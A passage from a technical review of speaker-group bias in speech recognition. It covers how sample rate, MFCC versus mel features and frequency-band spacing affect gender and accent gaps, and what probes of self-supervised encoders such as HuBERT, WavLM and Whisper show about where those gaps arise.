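Hutiri and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which settings affected the scores. This method measures how much the 17,280 scores vary around their average, then divides that variation among the settings. If 8 kHz and 16 kHz networks have different average scores, the sample rate accounts for some of the variation. If the difference between the two rates is larger in one dataset than in another, the combination of rate and dataset also accounts for some. An *F* statistic compares the variation due to each setting with the unexplained variation, and a large *F* means that the effect is unlikely to be random scatter between networks.

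The fitted model explained 96% of the variation in accuracy and 66% of the variation in bias. According to the published sums of squares, the dataset alone accounts for about 59 of those 66 percentage points. Within a dataset, the settings explain roughly 88% of the variation in accuracy but only 17% of the variation in bias. A developer can therefore use the settings to predict a network's accuracy fairly well, but not the gap between men and women. Some of the unexplained variation may come from random differences between training runs, which Ginjala and colleagues found to affect group gaps much more than overall accuracy.

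By the same figures, changing the sample rate changed MCC by an average of 2.8 points and bias by about 0.01. Changing the architecture changed them by an average of 8.6 points and 0.015. Bias varied much more between datasets, whose average scores typically lay about 0.06 from the overall mean.

*DeepFense* (2026) also found that the dataset can determine which gender has the higher error rate, though in fake-speech detection. Five detectors all did worse on women after training on one corpus and worse on men after training on another, in which women supplied 81% of the clips. Unequal numbers of male and female clips are a less likely explanation for the command networks, because their training batches were balanced.

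### Why 8 kHz might hurt women more

A recording sampled at 8 kHz contains no frequencies above 4 kHz. *Extension spectrale d'un signal de parole de la bande téléphonique* (2016) notes that telephone speech, which stops at about 3.5 kHz, loses clarity, especially for women. Listeners rely on high frequencies to distinguish "s", "f" and "sh". Women's resonances are about 20% higher than men's, so a fixed cut-off may remove more of what identifies their speech sounds.

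Kinyarwanda fits this explanation, although Hutiri and colleagues treat it as an exception to the general pattern. If 8 kHz sampling hurts women more than men, it should widen the gap where men are ahead and narrow it where women are ahead. A more direct test would compare men's and women's errors on words with and without these sounds. Bias is a ratio of accuracies, so it also rises slightly when accuracy falls and the gap stays the same, but with a six-point gap, the 2.8-point loss of accuracy would add only about 0.003.

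### Features that reverse the gap

MFCCs usually gave higher accuracy than mel spectrograms, especially in low-latency networks at 8 kHz. Increasing the number of bands quickly reduced accuracy with mel spectrograms but hardly affected it with MFCCs. Using 10 MFCCs instead of 14 also made little difference.

On Google Speech Commands, the choice of feature also changed which gender had higher accuracy. With mel spectrograms, low-latency networks at 8 kHz were more accurate for women, but with MFCCs they were more accurate for men. In each of the other datasets, the same gender had higher accuracy with both features.

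The reversal may not hold at 16 kHz even on Google Speech Commands. Hutiri and colleagues also report that low-latency networks tended to be more accurate for women across both sample rates. Five-sixths of those networks used MFCCs, so most of the MFCC networks at 16 kHz must have been more accurate for women, the opposite of the result at 8 kHz.

An earlier experiment by the same team, on Google Speech Commands alone, found that the feature with the smaller gender gap depended on the architecture. *Characterising the Role of Pre-Processing Parameters in Audio-based Embedded Machine Learning*, by Toussaint, Mathur and colleagues, reports that at 16 kHz, MFCCs made the low-latency network both more accurate and more equal between men and women. In the larger network, mel spectrograms gave the smaller gap, but the choice of feature had no significant effect on accuracy, so a developer who compared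 only accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer either.

### Many networks, few test sets

The number of networks makes these results look more certain than they are. All 3,456 networks for a language were tested on the same people. If the women in the German test set happened to have noisier microphones than the men, every network could do worse on women. The *F* statistics show that a setting had a consistent effect on these recordings, but not that it would have the same effect on other speakers. The Kinyarwanda results are especially uncertain because that dataset had about a tenth as many speakers as the others.

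Most of the test speakers in the four Common Voice datasets were probably also in the training data. Hutiri and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the speaker-word pairs to the training set. A volunteer's recording of "school" could therefore be in the test set while her recording of "people", perhaps from the same sentence, was in the training set. If a test speaker had recorded one other word, the chance that it was in the training set was 80%. If she had recorded four others, the chance that at least one was in the training set was 99.8%.

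The splits that Mazumder and colleagues published with their collection can also put the same speaker in both the training and test sets, because they separate speakers only within each word. Of the five datasets, only Google Speech Commands clearly tests unseen speakers, and the effect of the features was least consistent there. The gaps in the other datasets were mostly measured on seen speakers, and could be larger or smaller for unseen ones.

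Hutiri and colleagues suggest a simple way to reduce bias: choose the least biased network among those within 1.5% of the best accuracy. For low-latency networks at 8 kHz on Google Speech Commands, this reduced bias from 0.041 to 0.0018 and lowered MCC only from 0.778 to 0.775. For larger networks at 16 kHz, bias fell from 0.012 to 0.00077.

However, the networks appear to have been chosen and scored on the same test clips, so some of the improvement is luck. The original bias of 0.012 corresponds to a gap of about one point, which could be due to chance in a test with at most a few thousand clips from women. The final bias corresponds to one or two of those clips. The remedy is still worth trying, but it needs to be tested on a second set of speakers to see whether the smaller gap persists.

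### How a feature can help overall and widen the gap

A feature can raise accuracy for both men and women and still widen the gap between them if it helps one group more. For example, if accuracy starts at 70% for both groups and rises to 82% for men and 78% for women, a four-point gap appears. A feature can also help one group and harm the other, as happened in an experiment in *Exploring Dynamic Parameters for Vietnamese Gender-Independent ASR* (Leang, Castelli and colleagues, 2025).

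The experiment used recognisers trained on 12 people and tested on two men and two women not in the training set, with seven different test groups. It compared 6 MFCCs, computed from 6 frequency bands, with 13 MFCCs from 13 bands. It also combined the 6 MFCCs with features intended to vary less between men and women. These features are the average frequencies in lower parts of the spectrum divided by the average frequency in a higher part. A shorter vocal tract raises all the resonances by roughly the same proportion, so their ratios change little. The combined version also included a normalised substitute for pitch.

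| Training speakers | Features | WER, men | WER, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 men | 6 MFCCs | 13.0% | 14.6% | 1.5 points |
| 12 men | 13 MFCCs | 9.4% | 16.0% | 6.6 points |
| 12 men | 6 MFCCs, ratios and pitch | 9.3% | 12.6% | 3.3 points |
| 6 men, 6 women | 6 MFCCs | 14.2% | 10.6% | 3.6 points |
| 6 men, 6 women | 13 MFCCs | 10.2% | 8.2% | 2.0 points |
| 6 men, 6 women | 6 MFCCs, ratios and pitch | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 points |
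| 12 women | 6 MFCCs | 15.5% | 11.5% | 4.0 points |
| 12 women | 13 MFCCs | 13.4% | 9.8% | 3.6 points |
| 12 women | 6 MFCCs, ratios and pitch | 11.7% | 9.5% | 2.2 points |

With only men in the training data, the more detailed MFCCs cut men's errors by more than a quarter but increased women's. Overall WER still fell, from 14.1% to 12.7%. When the training data included both genders, the more detailed MFCCs reduced errors for both and narrowed the gap. Leang and colleagues suggest that finer features capture more detail specific to one gender, which does not generalize to the other.

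That can't be the full explanation, because the extra detail helped men even when all the training speakers were women. With 28 speakers, a few of them could have caused the difference. The language model was also trained on all the transcripts, including those of the test recordings, so the error rates are lower than they would be for new sentences.

The ratio features improved results for the group missing from training. After training on men, women's WER was 12.6% with the ratios and pitch, compared with 16.0% with 13 MFCCs, while men's WER was practically the same with either set. When both genders were in the training data, overall WER was about 9.5% with either set, so the features helped mainly when one gender was left out.

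### Why a later experiment preferred mel spectrograms

Baranger and Maison also trained on Google Speech Commands, but found mel spectrograms better than MFCCs. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Hutiri and colleagues. With the larger network at 16 kHz, the only sample rate Baranger and Maison used, Hutiri and colleagues found mel spectrograms less accurate than MFCCs on every dataset except Google Speech Commands.

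Network size and training time could account for much of the remaining difference. Baranger and Maison's networks had up to 37 million parameters and trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 10 passes for networks designed for small devices. Their best network with clean training and mel spectrograms had an error rate of 2.7%. The best MCC that Hutiri and colleagues report for Google Speech Commands before removing any weights is 0.877, which corresponds to an error rate of about 12%. MFCCs give a small network a compact summary that it might not have the capacity to learn. A larger network can learn its own summary and also use the detail that MFCCs discard.

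The number of bands doesn't explain the difference, because Baranger and Maison used 64 mel bands, and Hutiri and colleagues' networks became less accurate with mel spectrograms as the number of bands rose from 20 to 80. However, Baranger and Maison's MFCCs had 20 coefficients instead of 10–14. Training the small networks for longer would show how much of the disagreement comes from training time. Baranger and Maison did not score men and women separately, so their preference for mel spectrograms isn't evidence about the gender gap.

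### Other ways to space the frequency bands

The spacing of the frequency bands may also affect groups differently. In *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) compared seven ways of dividing the spectrum, using networks with five million parameters and Common Voice speech in 11 languages. Their groups are speakers of tonal languages, such as Vietnamese and Thai, in which pitch can change the meaning of a word, and speakers of non-tonal languages, such as English and German.

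| Front end | Filters | CER, tonal languages | WER, non-tonal languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 40, fixed | 31.2% | 18.7% |
| ERB, another scale based on hearing | 32, fixed | 26.4% | 17.8% |
| SincNet | 64, learned | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| LEAF | 64, learned | 25.8% | 17.5% |

Chauhan and Pundhir report that LEAF, which learns where to place its filters, narrows the gap between tonal and non-tonal languages by 34%, and that ERB narrows it by 31%. But they calculate the gap by subtracting a word error rate from a character error rate, so its size has no clear meaning. The comparison within each group is sound. Replacing mel with ERB reduced errors by 15% in tonal languages and by 5% in non-tonal ones.

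They attribute this to pitch. Between 200 and 500 Hz, their mel filters are 59 to 80 Hz apart, while they estimate that a listener can detect changes of 2 to 5 Hz. LEAF's filters give this explanation some support. After training on tonal languages, LEAF placed 42% of its filters between 80 and 500 Hz, compared with 23% for mel. The explanation works less well for ERB, because by the standard formula 32 ERB filters are about 47 Hz apart at 200 Hz and 79 Hz at 500 Hz, which is hardly finer than mel. SincNet also learns its filters but barely improved on mel, so letting a network choose its own frequency bands doesn't reliably help.

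Differences between languages also can't show whether a front end works equally well for people who speak the same language. Chauhan and Pundhir did not compare men with women, or accents within a language. The benchmark they released includes demographic labels, so researchers could use it to make these comparisons.

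## Probes of self-supervised features by speaker group

Baranger and Maison got their lowest error rates with self-supervised features, but they didn't score speaker groups separately. Several 2026 studies did, using *probes*, which are very simple models trained on one frozen layer of a network to test what that layer contains.

### Learning from hidden speech

In *HuBERT* (2021), Hsu, Bolte and colleagues trained a network to fill in missing stretches of audio, in four steps:

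1. Describe each short frame of a recording by its MFCCs and how they are changing, then sort the frames into 100 clusters of similar frames.
2. Pick 8% of the frames at random and hide ten frames, or 0.2 seconds, starting from each. Some stretches overlap, and a little over half of the recording disappears.
3. Train the network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame from the speech around it.
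4. Sort the frames again, this time by the network's own internal outputs, and repeat the training with the new clusters.

The loss is

loss = −Σ log p(correct cluster of frame *t*, given the visible speech)

with the sum taken over the hidden frames only. A frame adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the correct cluster a probability of 50%, and 0.11 at 90%.

Using the first, crude clusters, Hsu and colleagues got a WER of 17.9% on difficult audiobook speech when they summed over only the hidden frames. When they summed over the visible frames instead, WER was 96.4%, because the network only learned to imitate the clustering. The second round of clusters matched phonemes (speech sounds) much better than the first. With 500 clusters in each case, knowing a frame's cluster removed 69% of the uncertainty about its phoneme, compared with 29% for clusters made from MFCCs.

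This training could make features depend less on the speaker. To predict a hidden sound, the network has to learn which sounds tend to follow which. Those patterns are largely the same for everyone who speaks the language, so it helps to represent an "s" similarly whoever says it. But the loss does not reward discarding information about the voice. If a man's "ah" and a child's "ah" fall into different clusters, the network predicts better when it uses the visible speech to keep track of the voice.

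### Separate directions for voice and sound

A network can keep both kinds of information without mixing them. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied two models with a related training task and found that voices and phonemes vary along nearly perpendicular directions in the features. That makes the voice easy to remove. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the speaker directions, the cleaned feature is

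h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

which leaves anything perpendicular to *U* unchanged. The cleaned features distinguished phonemes better, and the method also removed the voices of speakers who had played no part in finding *U*. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found similar separation in all the trained Transformer models they examined.

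Subtracting a constant voice component works well if a feature is roughly the sum of a sound component and a voice component. But an accent may change one vowel a lot and another not at all, and the subtraction would leave those changes in place.

Other researchers retrain the network to ignore the voice. *ContentVec* (2022) adapts HuBERT this way and reports consistent gains on tasks that depend on what someone said, but warns that removing speaker information can easily remove speech content too. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (Chang, 2023) presents Spin, a method that alters the voice in a copy of each recording and trains the network to predict one version's clusters from the other. *fastabx* (2025) confirms that features are worse at telling speakers apart after Spin, as intended. *SpidR* (2025) compares many English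 models and reports that masked prediction works better with extra training to ignore speaker and acoustic differences. Masked prediction alone evidently leaves some harmful dependence on the voice, but these scores are averages over speakers and don't show which groups benefit from removing it.

### Group gaps from the first layer

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026), Herron, Hjuler and colleagues trained probes on every layer of eight encoders, the parts of speech models that turn sound into features. Seven are self-supervised: four versions of wav2vec 2.0, two of WavLM and one of BEST-RQ. The eighth is the encoder of Whisper-medium, which learned from transcripts. HuBERT is not included, although WavLM builds on its design. Each probe was a single linear layer, and the encoder stayed frozen. One set of probes transcribed speech and another identified the speaker.

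Most of the results come from the Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset, 166 hours of smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people. Its labels cover gender, age, US regional dialect and whether the person is a native English speaker. The youngest age band is 9–16. The researchers also used Fair-Speech, which contains only adults and doesn't identify individual speakers in its public version. They estimated speaker identities by clustering similar voices, so some people may be in both the training and test sets.

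They used two measures:

relative group error = group's WER − WER over the whole test set

group bias = mean of |relative group error| over the groups

If native speakers have a WER of 20%, non-native speakers have 30%, and the overall WER is 22%, the relative errors are −2 and +8 points, and the bias is 5. With two groups, the bias is half the gap between them as long as the overall WER lies between theirs. With more groups, the bias can be small even when one group has a much higher WER than the rest. If four equally large age groups have a WER of 20% and a fifth has 30%, the gap is still ten points but the bias is only 3.2.

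Group differences appeared from the first layer. Children and non-native speakers had the highest transcription errors relative to other speakers, while gender made little difference. As overall WER fell from layer to layer, group bias rose, and the best layers for transcription had nearly the largest bias. On Sonos, this negative correlation between WER and bias was statistically significant for age and native status in all eight encoders, and for dialect in seven. However, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 24 layers provide much less evidence than 24 separate experiments would.

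An encoder trained only on French showed the same pattern for non-native speakers of English, so a shortage of accented English in the self-supervised training data can't be the whole explanation.

A linear probe trained mostly on one group could add bias of its own. In Khani and Liang's regression, a single straight line fitted to equally noisy data from both groups produced larger errors for the minority. Herron and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a linear probe is too simple to add much bias, so the bias they measured "necessarily comes from" the encoder.

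The bias measure also drops the sign, so it can't show which group is worse off. This matters for native status on Fair-Speech, where Herron and colleagues found in a separate benchmarking paper that non-native speakers often had lower error rates than native speakers. When they divided the native speakers by ethnicity, only Black speakers had clearly higher error rates. A large native-status bias on Fair-Speech may therefore have little to do with foreign accents.

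### When a layer fails everyone

Better features seem less fair partly because the earliest layers are useless for transcription. When nearly every word is wrong for every speaker group, the groups' error rates can't differ much.

One way to hold a group's disadvantage constant is to fix its odds of an error, the number of wrong words for each correct one. In this invented example, the worse-served group always has 1.5 times the odds of the other group:

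| WER, better-served group | WER, worse-served group | Group gap | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 1.02 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points | 1.07 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 1.20 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 points | 1.36 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points | 1.46 |

As accuracy falls, the gap widens until about half the words are right and then narrows, while the ratio keeps rising. The disadvantage in odds stays constant.

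The speaker-identification probes also fit this curve. They were most accurate in the early layers, where group bias was lowest, and bias grew as errors increased. Herron and colleagues present this as the opposite of the pattern for transcription, but the same curve could produce both patterns, since speaker identification starts near 0% error and transcription starts near 100%. Recalculating the published results as odds would show how much of each pattern remains.

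Dividing bias by overall WER would not solve the problem. The researchers rejected that option because WER would then be part of both variables being correlated. If bias in points rises while overall WER falls, the ratio of bias to WER must rise even faster.

### The same test with a deeper decoder

A linear probe may also miss information that a real recogniser would use. Herron and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that a deeper decoder would remove the gaps. An earlier experiment supports their doubt. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) fed frozen features into a trainable network with eight Transformer layers and trained it on 100 hours of audiobooks. They compared four self-supervised models with ordinary mel features and tested all five on unseen speakers of African American English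 and of mainstream American English. The last column is calculated from their WERs and treats WER as a simple share of wrong words.

| Features | WER, African American English | WER, mainstream English | Group gap | Max/min ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 points | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 points | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 points | 1.35 | 1.74 |
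| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 points | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 points | 1.32 | 1.44 |

All four self-supervised models cut error rates by more than 20 points for both groups. Three of them also widened the gap between the groups, and compression explains only part of the widening. If HuBERT had kept the odds ratio of the mel features, its gap would have been about ten points instead of 13.9. The fourth model, WavLM, had both the lowest error rates and the narrowest gap in points.

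WavLM's pretraining might explain this, because it included podcasts and YouTube videos as well as audiobooks, and it mixed unrelated audio into the speech, which is a form of noise training. The comparison can't separate these possible causes. XLS-R was also trained on varied speech, in many languages, but it didn't narrow the gap.

The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the two groups come from different corpora. The African American English recordings are interviews from several cities, while the mainstream speakers, all aged 18–25, were recorded in a sound-treated booth. Chang and colleagues matched the clips by speaker age, gender and length, but an automatic rating of audio quality still averaged 2.29 out of 5 for the interviews and 3.00 for the booth recordings. Better features may help partly because they are more robust to poor recordings, and this would affect the two groups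 unequally.

The features seem to contain more information about dialect than these recognisers use, so a decoder trained on the right speech might do better. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, looked at words in which speakers of African American English drop a final consonant, so that "test" becomes "tes". For words ending in "nt" or "nd", they trained a small probe on the "n" alone, using examples in which the speaker had dropped the last sound. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish complete "nt" words from complete "nd" words spoken by other people. Its accuracy was about 93.5% with wav2vec 2.0 and 95% with Whisper-small, compared with around 50% for guessing.

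That doesn't necessarily mean the missing "t" left a trace in the "n". Each frame's features also reflect the surrounding speech, and the training and test data were split by speaker but not by word, so the probe may have predicted the "t" by identifying the word "went". Either way, the features contained enough information for a decoder to supply the right consonant.

### Training a network to hide the speaker

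Fine-tuning adapts the whole encoder, not just a layer on top. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on Common Voice and repeated the probes. Errors fell, particularly in the later layers, but group bias hardly changed, so the bias became larger relative to the remaining errors.

They also tried *adversarial training*, which is meant to hide who is speaking. A classifier attached to a late layer learns to identify the speaker. Training adjusts the classifier to succeed and the encoder to make it fail, by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder:

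encoder gradient = gradient of transcription loss − λ × gradient of speaker loss

Here λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the classifier. A second classifier, attached to a middle layer with the normal gradient sign, encourages the network to represent the speaker there before discarding that information in later layers. Group bias with both classifiers was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

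*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same research group first published in 2025, suggests why. The researchers trained probes to predict a speaker's group instead of the words. Fine-tuning the models for transcription made gender and age much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect, ethnicity and native status remained about as detectable as before. Adversarial training removed still more information about gender and age but had little effect on the other three.

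Herron and colleagues suggest that gender and age mostly affect the sound of a voice, for example its pitch, which a recogniser can ignore. Dialect affects which sounds stand for which words, and a recogniser may need that information. The features revealed ethnicity least, barely in some models and not at all in others.

Removing accent information could increase errors if a recogniser needs it to interpret vowels. In Amazon's experiment, giving the recogniser a speaker's cohort label cut that cohort's errors by 10%. Fine-tuning makes age harder to detect, but recognisers still make more errors on children's speech than on adults', so making a group harder to detect isn't enough to close its accuracy gap.

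### Probes that fitted their training speakers

The group-prediction study also gave direct evidence that a model can overfit to its training speakers even with strong features. The first probes, which were linear, did far better on the training speakers than on new ones. They had learned to link individual voices to group labels, such as "woman from New England", instead of learning what members of a group have in common.

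The dimensions of the features make this easy. Each recording becomes a list of up to 1,024 numbers, and a linear boundary in a space of that size can split up to 1,025 points into any two groups, barring unusual arrangements of the points. Sonos has 1,038 speakers, and only some of them are in the training set. If each person's recordings lie close together, a probe can label nearly everyone correctly without learning anything general. Individual voices were easy to separate, as other probes identified more than 1,000 speakers almost perfectly.

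Herron and colleagues fixed this with gradient reversal, this time inside the probe. They reduced the features to five numbers. One classifier predicted the group from those five, and another predicted the speaker, with its gradient reversed. The five numbers therefore had to help predict the group without helping identify the speaker. Reducing the features to five numbers doesn't by itself restrict a linear probe for a two-way label like gender, so most of the effect must have come from the reversal.

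Nearly every recording of one person has the same group label, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the voice. In transcription, the same voice says many different words, so recognising it helps only indirectly. The experiment therefore shows that self-supervised features carry enough information for a model to fit individual speakers, but it can't show how many word errors this causes.

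### Scattered and shifted phonemes

Accuracy gaps between speaker groups can have two causes in the features, which Herron, Rossato and colleagues call systematic and random error in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026). In systematic error, a group's version of a phoneme is consistently shifted. For instance, speakers with a certain accent may produce a "v" that lands where other people's "b" does. Training on more of that group's speech should help. In random error, the group's version is scattered, landing near "b" one time and near "f" the next, so no fixed boundary can separate the phonemes.

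They used 951 people from the Sonos dataset and the 25 most common phonemes, with 30 examples of each phoneme per person. A linear probe identified the phoneme from the features of an encoder fine-tuned for transcription. The table gives results for each encoder's best layer, with equal numbers of training speakers from each group. F1 is at most 1, and each gap is the percentage difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

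| Encoder | F1 | Gender gap | Age gap | Accent gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-large | 0.91 | 0.64% | 2.74% | 4.48% | 2.43% |
| XLS-R | 0.90 | 0.21% | 3.02% | 6.23% | 2.34% |
| WavLM-base+ | 0.88 | 0.08% | 3.85% | 5.26% | 2.39% |
| Whisper-medium | 0.88 | 0.03% | 3.51% | 6.33% | 1.90% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 0.87 | 0.21% | 4.18% | 7.70% | 3.46% |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.86% | 3.95% | 7.28% | 3.01% |

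Among these encoders, the more accurate ones tend to have narrower gaps for age and accent, the reverse of the pattern across layers. The curve of constant odds predicts this narrowing when errors are low. However, the accent gap is roughly 40–55% of the error rate (taken as 1 minus F1) for every encoder, and this share does not tend to shrink as accuracy improves.

Balanced training did not remove the gaps, so an unequal mix of speakers in the probe's training data can't be their only cause. To look for shifted phonemes, the researchers trained other probes on one group at a time, keeping the total number of speakers the same. Training only on children did not improve results for any group, including children. Native speakers and those with Asian or Spanish first languages each did slightly better with probes trained on their own group, but the gains were not significant for every encoder.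 African American speakers did not benefit, though only 98 people in Sonos have an ethnicity label. The same groups nearly always did best or worst, whichever group the probe was trained on.

To measure scatter, they took each speaker's examples of a phoneme and calculated the squared distance from each one to its three nearest neighbours. They chose this over the distance to the average because some phonemes, such as "r" in the later layers, form two tight clusters with the average in the empty space between them. Scatter was greater for children than for adults, and for African American speakers than for white ones. By the final layers it was also greater for non-native speakers. Phonemes with more scatter were harder to identify in every encoder. Adversarial training reduced neither the scatter nor the small benefit of training on one's own group.

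Herron and colleagues conclude that random error is probably the larger obstacle. That seems reasonable for children, whose speech varies more from one utterance to the next. But some of the scatter may come from the software that marked where each phoneme begins and ends. If it is less accurate for children or unfamiliar accents, their examples will contain bits of neighbouring sounds and look more scattered than they are. The evidence against shifts is also weaker than it appears, because a linear probe trained on everyone can often draw a boundary that suits two differently placed clusters. Training on one group would then add little even though the phoneme had moved.

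### Lower average error, uneven gains

Self-supervised features have lowered average error more reliably than they have narrowed gaps between speaker groups. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, error fell for speakers of both dialects, but the max/min error ratio rose with all four models, even WavLM.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five recognisers, two of them self-supervised, on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while dropping a final consonant mainly affected recognition of that word. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

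Mojarad and Tang also cite a comparison of 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. The gap has shrunk when developers targeted the dialect in training. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier project that used a classifier to find African American English in a large collection of untranscribed speech, then trained on that speech with machine-made transcripts. This reduced the disparity in WER by 38.5%.
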